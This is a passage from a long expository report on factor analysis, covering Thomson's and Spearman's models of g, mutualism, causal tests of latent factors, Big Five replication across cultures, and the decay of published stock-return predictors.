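| A and C | 3,969 | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 0.63 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| B and C | 3,136 | 80 × 70 = 5,600 | 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |

In general, two tests that draw on proportions p_i and p_j of the elements have an expected correlation of √(p_i p_j), which is what one factor with loadings √p_i and √p_j would give. One factor can fit most sets of three positive correlations, so three tests are an easy case. But the correlations still pass Spearman's check when we add a fourth test that draws on 36 per cent of the elements. Its correlations with A, B and C are 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42, and all three products equal 0.3024.

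The sum of all 10,000 elements correlates with the tests at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, exactly as g should. So each person has a number that behaves like g, but it is a total, and two people can have the same total with quite different elements.

A shared pool could also explain the seamen's results. If every broad battery samples the same pool, every battery's g approximates the same total, so the g factors should agree almost perfectly. The Cattell test's lower figure could fit too, because its four similar puzzles might keep drawing on the same elements and give a g weighted towards them. Spearman's followers can explain that figure just as easily, by saying that skill at matrix puzzles got mixed up with g. Agreement between batteries rules out a g that depends on the choice of tests, but it does not favour a single cause over a large pool of small ones.

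Better statistics on the same scores are unlikely to settle whether Thomson's or Spearman's model is correct. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived Thomson's model. *Measuring mental capacity* then showed how to fit it to data, but called it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's. In Thomson's model, each score is the sum of very many small independent elements, so the scores are close to normally distributed, and a joint normal distribution has no structure beyond its means and covariances.

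*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of research notes, suggests looking at people's expected scores, without noise. A few factors would confine these to a flat surface within the space of possible scores, but thousands of elements would not. This might rule out a model with only common factors, but Spearman's model also includes an ability specific to each test, so its expected scores would not be confined to such a surface either.

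The best-known objections to Thomson's sampling theory are empirical. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) list three from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they should need few elements. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, although the theory seems to predict general ones. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the findings behind these objections are robust.

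Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects on different grounds that Thomson merely restated Spearman. Thomson said that "the laws of probability alone" tend to produce the pattern. Tredoux replies that the pattern also requires a pool of elements able to raise the score on any test, and that such a pool is just general intelligence divided into parts. The proportions p_i are the squared g loadings under another name. Tredoux also asks how a mind would divide a problem among thousands of independent elements and combine the partial answers, which Thomson never explained.

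Tredoux is right about the algebra, and right that chance alone does not produce the correlations. But Spearman's and Thomson's accounts differ about what would happen if somebody intervened. A drug that raised Spearman's g would improve scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading on g, while a lesson that strengthened a few hundred of Thomson's elements would improve scores only on the tests that used them.

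### Abilities that strengthen one another

Van der Maas and colleagues took their alternative from ecology. If the lakes in a region differ in water quality, plant life and fish, and lakes that are better in one respect tend to be better in the others, a factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality. Plants, fish and clean water can support one another, so an ecologist would not look for a hidden substance that good lakes contain more of.

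In their model of intelligence, known as mutualism, abilities do the same during childhood. Better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. The level x_i of each ability grows according to

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. The first term is ordinary growth that levels off. Here a_i is the speed of growth and K_i is the limit the ability would reach on its own, which depends on genes and environment. The second term adds the help from other abilities, with M_ij as the strength of ability j's effect on ability i. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

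x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

Every adult ability is therefore its own limit plus some help from the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities and set every M_ij to 0.05. They drew the 16 limits independently, so that a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for language. Solving the equation for this case gives

x_i = (K_i + 0.2T) / 1.05

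where T is the sum of a person's 16 limits. Since 0.2T enters every ability, any two abilities correlate at 1.04/2.04, or about 0.51. The simulation duly produced correlations close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted the results well. A second simulation had no mutual help but gave the limits a correlation of 0.5 with one another, as a common cause would. Its correlations and eigenvalues looked much the same. When the help and the correlation between limits were both absent, no factor appeared.

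If all abilities strengthen each other equally, the mutualism model implies exactly the same correlations as one factor with equal loadings. When abilities strengthened each other more within four groups than between them, the model produced four group factors with a general factor above them, which is the hierarchy that real test batteries tend to show. Some versions of the model, such as one in which each ability strengthens only the next in a circle, match no factor model.

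As with Thomson's total, two people can have the same T for different reasons, one because of memory and the other because of language. The models differ in how far the effect of an improvement spreads. In the simulated case, raising the limit for memory by 1 point would raise memory by 1.14 and each other ability by 0.19. In Thomson's model, only the tests that used the improved elements would benefit.

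Gilles Gignac reasoned that if abilities begin unconnected and strengthen one another, the general factor should grow stronger through childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this on 5,200 people aged from 2½ to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. Van der Maas and Kan replied that Gignac's main premise was wrong. They could also criticize g factor theory because a century of research has brought no agreement on what psychological g is.

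Studies that follow the same children over time have not settled the matter either. Ren and colleagues (2026) reported that associative learning and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, strengthened each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested three times. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) could not get the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations. Models of this type use only those correlations.

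The original kind of model again gave a positive effect of learning on later intelligence, but the effect in the other direction was not statistically significant. Running the analysis backwards in time should have reversed the sign of a genuine effect, but the sign did not change. A model of change from one occasion to the next found no effect either way. Another model, in which the two abilities did not directly influence each other, also fitted very well. The results therefore give mutualism little support, but they don't refute it or show that a single g is responsible.

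### A cause, a construction or a summary

Three very different mechanisms can thus produce the same factor, and researchers disagree about what using a factor commits them to. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes three positions. A realist holds that the latent variable exists whether or not anyone measures it, and normally that it causes the scores. A constructivist regards it as something the human mind has constructed, which need not exist apart from measurement. An operationalist regards it as only a summary of the scores, usually a weighted sum.

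Borsboom and colleagues argue that the usual factor model makes sense only to a realist about latent variables. If a latent variable is just a sum of particular items, as an operationalist holds, then every set of items has its own latent variable, and two tests can never measure the same one. The operationalist would then struggle to explain why a computerised test can give people different questions and still place them on one scale.

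One objection to constructivism is that it can't explain how an estimate of intelligence could be wrong. A psychologist who estimates that John is more intelligent than Jane accepts that the estimate could be wrong, but this is only possible if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent.

They also compare two models of how a factor relates to its indicators. In a reflective model, the factor causes the indicators, as temperature causes the readings of several poor thermometers. In a formative model, the indicators make up the factor. For example, a pay rise improves someone's social position, but nobody gets a pay rise because their social position has improved. Realism fits the reflective model, while the other two positions fit the formative model better.

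None of this shows that g exists. The argument is that psychologists who treat their scores as estimates assume there is something to estimate, and Borsboom and colleagues say that a model's good fit does not establish that this thing exists. They cite a demonstration that if people toss coins and a researcher scores the tosses as answers to test items, the results fit a standard latent variable model perfectly. They also note that a model with six distinct types of people can imply the same correlations as one with five continuous factors, so a good fit does not show whether the latent variable is categorical or continuous.

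The usual model of general intelligence (g) compares people at one moment, so it can show at most that differences in g cause differences in scores. It does not show that each person has a quantity of g that acts when they solve a problem. Weinberger objected that a latent variable must act within individual people if it causes anything. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with making clear how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

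### A test of the causal reading

The causal reading does have a consequence that researchers can check without observing the factor. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, start from the one-factor model, with η for the factor:

X_i = λ_i η + ε_i

They add an outside variable Z, which could be a treatment, a later illness or anything else. On the causal reading, Z has no connection with the indicators except through η. Once we know a person's η, learning their Z should tell us nothing more about their answers. The average of X_i among people with a given value of Z must then be λ_i times their average η. It follows that

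cov(Z, X_i) = λ_i cov(Z, η)

and therefore

cov(Z, X_i) / λ_i = cov(Z, η)

The right-hand side contains no i, so the left-hand side must be the same for every indicator. We cannot observe cov(Z, η), but we can use the data to check whether the ratios are equal. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt state the result in terms of differences between group averages, which is equivalent when Z has two values.

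If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a training programme raises the factor by half a standard deviation, the scores should rise by 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 standard deviations. If the third score doesn't change, the programme cannot have worked only through a single factor, however well that factor fits the correlations. The same proportionality is required when the variable Z and the factor η merely share a cause, so researchers need not first remove all confounding.

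VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire whose answers psychologists usually add up into one score. The scale has very good statistical properties by the usual standards, and one factor accounts for much of the variation in the answers. An earlier analysis had tracked deaths over four years among 12,998 people in the US Health and Retirement Study. For four of the items, satisfied people had a risk of death between 0.72 and 0.85 times that of dissatisfied people. For "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the ratio was 0.98, or practically no difference.

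With complete records from 12,135 people, the test rejected a single causal factor. The statistic was 57.25, whereas about 4 would be typical if the causal reading were true (P = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹). This version needs estimates of the loadings, which could be wrong if the leftover parts of the items correlate. A second version avoids these estimates by using a Z with at least three values and testing whether the differences between groups follow the same proportions on every item. It also clearly rejected a single causal factor, using four groups formed by combining death with earlier physical activity.

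VanderWeele and Vansteelandt stress that the scale may still be useful, because regret about one's life may well belong in a measure of satisfaction. The data rule out a single quantity, life satisfaction, that lies behind the five answers and has all the causal effects, but they don't show what should replace it. Without the item that doesn't fit, the other four might all relate to death in the same way, but researchers would have to check other outcomes too.

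Researchers have now run a closely related test on g. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade during the twentieth century, which is known as the Flynn effect. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this rise came about through an increase in g, using year of birth and test version as the outside variables. The data came from 1,187 American twins who were tested between 1957 and 1999, at ages 7 to 15, on three versions of a standard children's IQ test.

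The gains on the 11 subtests were not strictly proportional to their g loadings. Scores on performance subtests, such as arranging blocks, rose more than their loadings implied, and scores on verbal subtests rose less. A rise in g alone therefore can't explain the Flynn effect in these data. But the model had only one factor, and Giangrande and colleagues acknowledge that the test is known to have others, such as verbal and performance factors. A defender of g could say that g rose along with one of these narrower abilities.

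Passing the test would not have proved much either. Suppose better schooling raised each of Thomson's 10,000 elements by the same small amount d. A mental test that uses a proportion p_i of them would gain 10,000 × p_i × d points. Divided by the test's standard deviation, 100√p_i, the gain is 100 × √p_i × d, which is proportional to the loading √p_i. The ratio of gain to loading would then be the same for every mental test, even without a single cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would count repeated passes, with many treatments and outcomes, as evidence for a causal factor. That seems fair if some of the treatments are narrow enough to affect only part of Thomson's pool, because a broad treatment can produce the same ratios under his model as under Spearman's.

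### Factor score indeterminacy

Even if one factor caused all the scores, the scores would not determine how much of that factor each person had. This problem is separate from the rotation problem, since it arises even with a single factor whose loadings are known exactly.

Let f be the factor, with a variance of 1, and let f̂ be the best estimate of it that anyone can make from a weighted sum of the test scores. Then

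f = f̂ + e

where e is the part of the factor that the tests miss. If ρ is the correlation between f and f̂, then f̂ has a variance of ρ² and e has a variance of 1 − ρ². The missing part e is uncorrelated with f̂ and with every test. Now reverse its sign:

f* = f̂ − e

The new variable also has a variance of 1, and it has the same correlation with every test as f does, so it has the same loadings and fits the factor model just as well. The correlation between the two versions is

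ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that the correlation between two versions of the same factor can be as low as 2ρ² − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the factor and its best estimate from the test scores. Even when ρ is 0.9, the two versions may correlate at only 0.62. Someone whose estimated score is 0.5 could then have 0.94 on one version and 0.06 on the other, and no calculation from the test scores could show which was right. When ρ is about 0.71, the two versions may be uncorrelated.

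More tests reduce the uncertainty, provided they measure the same factor. For the three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, ρ is about 0.94 and the bound is 0.75. Sixteen tests with loadings of 0.71 each would raise ρ to about 0.97 and the bound to about 0.88. The uncertainty disappears only as ρ approaches 1.

The two versions of g pose a practical problem because they could relate differently to things other than the tests. The missing part e does not correlate with the tests, but it might still correlate with income, health or some property of the brain. To find out which version is g, researchers would need to measure the underlying quantity in some other way, and they have not agreed on what that quantity is.

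A sparse autoencoder does not have this problem, because its encoder calculates every feature's value directly from the activations and leaves nothing to guess. In that respect its features are more like the weighted sum f̂ than the factor f. But being able to calculate a feature exactly is not evidence that it corresponds to anything in the model or the world.

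## The Big Five personality factors in different populations

Personality psychologists have relied heavily on replication to argue that their factors are real. If the same factors appear in country after country, they are unlikely to be an accident of one sample. The Big Five are the factors psychologists have tested most often in this way. They are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to new experience, and neuroticism, a tendency to worry and get upset. Some researchers score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability.

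The Big Five came from ordinary vocabulary. Researchers assumed that people have words for the differences in character that matter to them, so they collected adjectives, had people rate themselves or others on them, and factor-analysed the ratings. Early studies produced several competing lists before most psychologists settled on five factors. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* recounts that later work added traits from existing questionnaires. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013) point out in *How Universal Is the Big Five?* that no theory had predicted the number of factors or which traits would go together. The case for the factors therefore depends heavily on whether studies keep finding them.

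In a 2005 study by Robert McCrae and colleagues, college students in 50 cultures each used a long questionnaire, the NEO-PI-R, to describe someone they knew well, almost 12,000 people in all. The researchers compared the factors in each culture with an American standard, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. According to Gurven and colleagues, average agreement was below 0.90 only in India, Morocco, Botswana and Nigeria. The lowest figures for any single factor were for openness, at 0.53 in Botswana and 0.56 in Nigeria.

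### The congruence coefficient

These figures are congruence coefficients. If x_i is the loading of question i on a factor in one population, and y_i is its loading on the matching factor in another, then

φ = Σ x_i y_i / √(Σ x_i² × Σ y_i²)

This is the cosine similarity of the two lists of loadings. Here is a made-up example with four questions and two factors:

| Question | Sociability, reference | Sociability, new sample | Diligence, reference | Diligence, new sample |
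|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Outgoing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Efficient | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Thorough | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For sociability, the products add up to 1.00 and the squares to 1.14 and 0.90, so φ = 1.00/√(1.14 × 0.90) = 0.99. For diligence, φ = 0.71/√(1.14 × 0.71) = 0.79. In the new sample, talkativeness has become part of diligence and thoroughness has nearly dropped out of it.

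The usual cut-offs come from Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge (2006), who based them on how similar practising factor analysts judged pairs of factors to be. A coefficient from 0.85 to 0.94 means fair similarity, and one above 0.95 means the factors count as equal. By this standard sociability has replicated and diligence has not, although the average of their coefficients, 0.89, is in the fair range. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes such cut-offs as mostly rules of thumb. Significance tests are a poor alternative, because they can give a significant result even for factors that are known to differ.

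Analysts can't compare the loadings directly because each sample's rotation is arbitrary. The verbal factor and the general factor from the four ability tests at the start of the report have a congruence of only 0.71, although they belong to two equally good descriptions of the same data. Analysts therefore first rotate the new factors to match the reference as closely as possible, which is called Procrustes rotation.

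This rotation gives the hypothesis its best chance, but it also inflates the coefficient, especially when there are few questions. With five factors and 15 questions, random loadings would produce an average coefficient of about 0.5 after the rotation. With 43 questions, the average would be about 0.3. A coefficient of 0.6 is therefore much weaker evidence in a short questionnaire than in a long one.

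### Two failures to find the five factors

Most participants in the early cross-cultural studies were students. Gurven and colleagues instead studied the Tsimane, who live by farming, hunting and fishing in lowland Bolivia. Only about a quarter of Tsimane adults can read. In 2009 and 2010 a Tsimane research assistant read a translation of the 44-item Big Five Inventory aloud to 632 adults, who had an average of 1.2 years of schooling. The translators left out one item, "has an active imagination", because they could not find wording that people understood consistently.

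Congruence with an American sample averaged 0.62, ranging from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.68 for conscientiousness. It was no higher among those who had been to school or spoke Spanish. In a second sample, 430 people rated their spouses instead of themselves, and the average was 0.56.

Only two Tsimane factors had good internal consistency, and each mixed traits from more than one Big Five factor. Gurven and colleagues call them prosociality (being outgoing, forgiving and original) and industriousness (being energetic, thorough and persevering). Both appeared in the self-ratings and the spouse ratings, with congruences of 0.89 and 0.91. Gurven and colleagues suggest that a small society offers few routes to success, mainly producing food and getting on with other people, so the traits that help with each tend to go together. Larger societies have more specialised roles, which might let traits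 vary more independently. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the factors.

Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, suspected the measurements instead. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They collected 29 surveys, most of them conducted face to face, covering 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. In the 23 datasets that shared the same 15 questions, the average congruence with American data was 0.73. Only two datasets had every question load most strongly on its intended factor.

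Laajaj and colleagues then analyzed data from 198,356 people in 14 of the same countries who had taken the test on a website. On the same 15 questions, the average congruence was 0.90, and in 10 of the 14 countries every question was grouped under the right factor. They conclude that cultural differences are unlikely to be the main reason for the poor survey results.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the two groups differed in much more than how they answered. The website's visitors had chosen to take a personality test in English, Spanish, German or Dutch, and 81 per cent had been to college, compared with 25 per cent of respondents in the main group of surveys. Restricting those surveys to people with some college education left the congruence at 0.73, so education alone does not explain the gap. But a Kenyan who takes an English personality test out of curiosity may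 resemble American students in ways other than education.

There is more direct evidence that interviews distort the answers. In the main group of surveys, the interviewer's identity explained an average of 5.3 per cent of the variation in trait scores, and up to 25 per cent in some regions. Interviewers often work in different places, so some of this could reflect real differences between the people they met. In Kenya, however, the researchers assigned interviewers at random, and the figure was still 9 per cent. In Colombia, they randomly assigned 330 farmers to be interviewed or to answer on paper. The paper answers fitted the five factors slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

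One assistant conducted all the interviews for the Tsimane self-ratings, so differences between interviewers can't explain the results. He also noted how shy each person seemed. Shyness correlated at −0.58 with extraversion, but almost as strongly with openness (−0.51) and agreeableness (−0.50). These traits may really go together among the Tsimane, or people who felt awkward with the interviewer may have given less flattering answers to everything.

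### False factors from answering habits

Some people tend to agree with questionnaire items whatever their content, and this habit, which psychologists call acquiescence, can produce a factor of its own. Suppose people answer four questions about whether they are talkative, outgoing, quiet and shy. Extraversion accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in each answer, and acquiescence, which is unrelated to extraversion, accounts for another 20 per cent. "Talkative" and "outgoing" then correlate at 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, while "talkative" and "quiet" correlate at −0.30 + 0.20 = −0.10.

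The eigenvalues of these correlations are 1.7, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5, so there appear to be two factors. The first separates outgoing people from quiet ones. All four questions load in the same direction on the second, which is just the habit of agreeing. Parallel analysis would keep this second factor in any large sample because the habit is a real pattern in the answers. It keeps difficulty factors for the same reason. The second factor would also replicate wherever people had the habit.

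Researchers can correct for acquiescence because they know which questions are opposites. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, someone might answer 5 to "relaxed during stressful situations" and 4 to "gets nervous easily". These answers average 4.5, but a consistent person's would average 3. Subtracting the extra 1.5 from both answers leaves 3.5 and 2.5. Laajaj and colleagues found 17 cases in which a question correlated negatively with others meant to measure the same trait, but only one after making this kind of correction.

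The correction did not recover the Big Five, however. The surveys' average of 0.73 already includes the correction, and among the Tsimane it lowered the average congruence from 0.62 to 0.60. Removing the 16 reverse-worded questions raised the Tsimane figure to 0.76. But using fewer questions raises the coefficient anyway, and when all the remaining questions are worded in the same direction, a habit of agreeing is hard to tell apart from the traits.

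Acquiescence is therefore only part of the explanation. People may also give the answers they think sound best, which Laajaj and colleagues could not measure, or understand a question differently than intended. Among the Tsimane, "reserved" and "talkative" loaded in the same direction on one factor, probably because people took "reserved" to mean modest. The evidence so far clearly shows that interviews and translations distort the factors, but not that undistorted answers from the same people would show the Big Five.

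### Measurement invariance

Researchers who want to compare groups need to know more than whether the loadings look similar. They test measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire works in the same way in each group. For one factor, the model of a person's answer to question i is

x_i = τ_i + λ_i f + ε_i

The new term, τ_i, is the intercept, the average answer from people whose factor score is zero. Each level of invariance adds a requirement to the one before:

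| Level | What must be the same in each group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions load on which factors | The general pattern, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings λ_i | How strongly the factor relates to other things, such as income |
| Scalar | The intercepts τ_i | Average levels of the factor |
| Strict | The variance of the leftover part ε_i | Also the spread of the raw scores |

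Suppose "talkative" has the same loading in two countries, but people with an average level of extraversion answer 3.0 in the first and 3.5 in the second, because talking a lot is considered more polite in the second. Metric invariance can still hold, so researchers could test whether extraverts earn more in both countries. But if they compared the countries' average answers to "talkative", they would wrongly conclude that people in the second country were more extraverted.

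The Big Five usually pass the lower levels of invariance testing. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites a study of large, nearly representative samples from 19 countries. In that study, a short questionnaire showed good configural and acceptable metric invariance, but not full scalar invariance, and was less reliable in countries with lower educational achievement. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports metric invariance across 31 countries for every factor except neuroticism. Careful translation may help. Rammstedt and co-authors tested six language versions of a newer questionnaire online, with samples matched to population quotas, and found the versions highly comparable.

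Scalar invariance doesn't rule out every bias, because the test detects questions that behave differently from the others. If a habit of agreeing raised every answer by the same amount, and the questions all had equal loadings and were worded so that agreeing indicated more of the trait, the questionnaire would still pass. The rise would appear in the model as a higher average level of the trait.

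### What a shared questionnaire can reproduce

Questionnaires contain many near-synonyms. Anyone who thinks of themselves as outgoing will probably also agree that they are talkative and sociable, so a questionnaire with five groups of similar questions could produce five factors wherever people understand the words. A careful translation would keep the same groups.

Researchers have begun to test how much of the structure lies in the questions' wording. *semanticfa* (2026) presents software that factor-analyses a questionnaire without any respondents. The software uses a language model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and analyses how similar the lists are. Early work found that the questions' meaning predicted almost nothing about people's answers to a five-factor questionnaire. More recent studies, which *semanticfa* reviews, have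 recovered structure in such questionnaires from the wording alone. But *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) reports that embeddings did not yield coherent traits without a theory to guide the analysis.

The five factors could be real even if the wording of the questions already contains them. People may have come to use "talkative" and "outgoing" in similar ways because the two kinds of behaviour go together. But finding the factors in another country's answers would then be weaker evidence than it seems, since the answers of anyone who understood the questions might show them.

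Studies that start from a population's own vocabulary instead of a translated questionnaire support the Big Five less well. Gurven and colleagues note that translated questionnaires gave a neuroticism factor in Italy, but studies of Italian personality words did not. Several such studies elsewhere found more than five factors, and openness often did not appear. McCrae and Paul Costa reply that not every trait has an adjective, so these studies confuse differences in personality with differences in language. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the English adjectives that produced the Big Five. A nonverbal questionnaire has also supported the five factors in several cultures, which is harder to explain by shared wording.

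As with g, a factor found by comparing people does not necessarily describe any one person. *If Gordon Allport was right* finds a reasonable Big Five structure in people's combined answers, but argues that such traits describe an abstract average person.

Changing who describes whom does not remove the problem if the describers share the same ideas about character. The 50-culture study used students' descriptions of other people, so its factors could partly reflect how students think about personality. Zoo employees' ratings of captive chimpanzees also show something like the Big Five. That may mean the factors are older than our species, or that the employees judged the chimpanzees with the same ideas they use for people. Counting how often each chimpanzee starts a fight or approaches a stranger would help separate the two explanations, because the counts would depend much less on the employees'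 ideas about which traits go together.

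## Stock-return predictors after their discovery

Finance offers unusually good evidence on how statistical discoveries fare after publication. Financial economists have published hundreds of patterns in stock returns, and each month brings new returns that nobody could have used to find the patterns already published. They can retest a pattern just by waiting, whereas psychologists who want to retest a personality factor have to find new people to question.

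A return predictor is a company characteristic associated with higher or lower future stock returns. Suppose a researcher suspects that companies whose assets have grown quickly make poor investments. Each June the researcher ranks all stocks by asset growth and divides them into ten equal groups. An imaginary investor buys the slowest-growing tenth and sells short the fastest-growing tenth, betting that its price will fall. The return on this long-short portfolio is the difference between the two groups' returns, so a general rise in the market largely cancels out.

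Anyone can look up a company's asset growth, so the predictor isn't latent in the way that g is. The hidden quantity is the portfolio's true average return, which luck obscures. Researchers judge it with a t-statistic:

t = average monthly return / (standard deviation of monthly returns / √number of months)

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) examines published predictors whose returns averaged 0.72 per cent a month in the original studies' sample periods, with a standard deviation of typically 3.5 per cent. Over 30 years, or 360 months, the standard error is 3.5/√360, or 0.18, and t, the average divided by the standard error, is about 3.9. By convention, a predictor is significant if t is above about 2 or below −2. If the true average were zero, chance would produce a t outside that range about one time in 20.

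Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, found 316 such factors in 313 papers. According to CXO Advisory, by their counts top journals published about one new factor a year in the 1980s and 18 a year between 2004 and 2012. The economist John Cochrane called the result a factor zoo. Journals seldom publish failed tests, and Harvey and colleagues add that finance journals seldom publish replications, so researchers gain more from finding a new factor than from checking an old one. *QRAFTI* (2026) notes that the same pressure encourages researchers to find a pattern first and then devise a theory for it.

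### The multiple-testing problem

Chen and colleagues built 29,315 candidate predictors from company accounts. If none had a real connection with returns, a test at the 5 per cent level would still pass about 1,466 of them on average (0.05 × 29,315). Correlations among the candidates don't change this average, but they make the actual number much less predictable, because when one ratio appears to predict returns by chance, closely related ratios usually do too.

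A higher hurdle lets fewer false predictors through:

| Minimum size of t | Chance of passing if the true return is zero | Expected false positives among 29,315 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 5% | 1,466 |
| 2.78 | 0.54% | 159 |
| 3.00 | 0.27% | 79 |
| 4.79 | 0.00017% | 0.05 |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent, but it rejects many real predictors. Harvey and colleagues consider it too strict. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false.

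The standard way to do this, due to Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect. With ten tests and a target of 5 per cent, the limit is 0.005 for the smallest p-value, 0.010 for the second, 0.015 for the third, and so on. The researcher finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then accepts that finding and every finding with a smaller p-value. If the six smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.045, and the other four are large, this method accepts four findings. The Bonferroni correction would accept two, and using no correction would accept six.

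These methods need the results of every test, and finance researchers mostly don't publish their failures. Harvey and colleagues give an example with made-up numbers, in which researchers try 700 factors and publish 100, of which 50 are false. Of the 600 they don't publish, 100 are real. Readers see only the 100 published factors and can't tell that half are false.

Harvey and colleagues therefore estimated how many tests had gone unreported, allowed for correlations among them, and concluded that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3.0. A 1973 test of whether riskier stocks earn more had a t-statistic of 2.57 and would fail this standard. They thought a factor derived from a theory should face a lower threshold than one found by searching, though still above 2. In *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026) again arrived at a minimum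 of 3.0, using a method that needs no assumption about how many tests researchers ran.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu also concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) points out that 158 of their 296 significant factors (53 per cent) fail the Bonferroni test. That failure rate alone doesn't support their conclusion, because a factor can fail a strict test and still be real.

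Data mining can also be used to estimate the share of false findings, because a computer can record every test it runs. In a typical published study's sample period, about 6,000 of the 29,315 candidates had a t-statistic larger than 2. Chance would be expected to produce at most 1,466 of these (5 per cent of all candidates), or about 24 per cent of the 6,000. Most published predictors should therefore be real too, provided that journals select predictors at least as well as data mining does. The estimate is rough because the candidates' results are correlated, so chance could have produced far more than 1,466 in any one period.

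### Decay after publication

Future returns give a more direct test, but they can take years to accumulate. Harvey and colleagues call out-of-sample testing the cleanest way to rule out false factors, but they warn that setting aside part of the existing data is not a genuine out-of-sample test, because researchers can already see those data.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 published predictors beyond their original samples. According to a summary by CFA Institute (2016), returns were 26 per cent lower after the sample ended and 58 per cent lower after publication. On average, a predictor that earned 1 per cent a month in the original study would have earned 0.74 per cent until publication and 0.42 per cent afterwards.

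McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 points to investors who read the research and traded on it. If many people buy the stocks with high predicted returns, prices rise and later returns fall. If they are right, the earlier drop of 26 per cent is a rough upper limit on how much of the original return was luck. Harvey and colleagues thought the true decay might be larger, because an earlier version of the study started with 82 predictors and left out the 10 whose original results McLean and Pontiff couldn't reproduce.

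The timing gives only weak support to the idea that publication causes the decay. Chen and colleagues split each predictor's history in three ways:

| Where the history is split | Average date | Monthly return before | Monthly return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the original sample | February 2000 | 0.72% | 0.37% |
| Spread of high-speed internet | December 2004 | 0.71% | 0.31% |
| Whichever date fits the data best | March 2001 | 0.80% | 0.25% |

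All three splits show a large drop at around the same time, so cheaper and faster trading could explain the decay about as well as publication does. Studying individual predictors does little to separate the two explanations, because their returns are so noisy. With a monthly standard deviation of 3.5 per cent, the standard error of a five-year average is 3.5/√60, or 0.45 per cent a month, which is larger than most of the changes researchers want to detect.

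This makes failure after publication hard to interpret. Unlike a personality factor, a real pattern in stock prices can disappear because researchers write about it. A predictor that stops working may have been noise all along, or it may have reflected a real mistake that investors have since corrected.

### Why replication studies disagree

Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang re-tested 452 published anomalies, which are return patterns that standard theory doesn't predict. They reported in 2020 that 65 per cent failed even the ordinary t-statistic hurdle of 1.96, and 82 per cent failed a hurdle of 2.78, which allows for multiple testing. Anomalies based on the costs and difficulties of trading had the highest failure rate. Digital AI Finance's *The Factor Zoo and the Replication Crisis* reports that 102 of 106 failed.

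Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023). They studied 153 factors in data from 93 countries and found that about 82 per cent replicated in the United States. Most also worked across the wider international sample. Chen and Zimmermann got a higher figure by following each original paper's method and sample period. According to CXO Advisory, 176 of the 180 predictors that Chen and Zimmermann classed as clear were significant again, as were 27 of the 30 they classed as likely.

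Chen and Zimmermann's result shows that the published calculations were mostly correct, but the patterns could still be due to luck, because a chance pattern will reappear when the same calculation is repeated on the same data.

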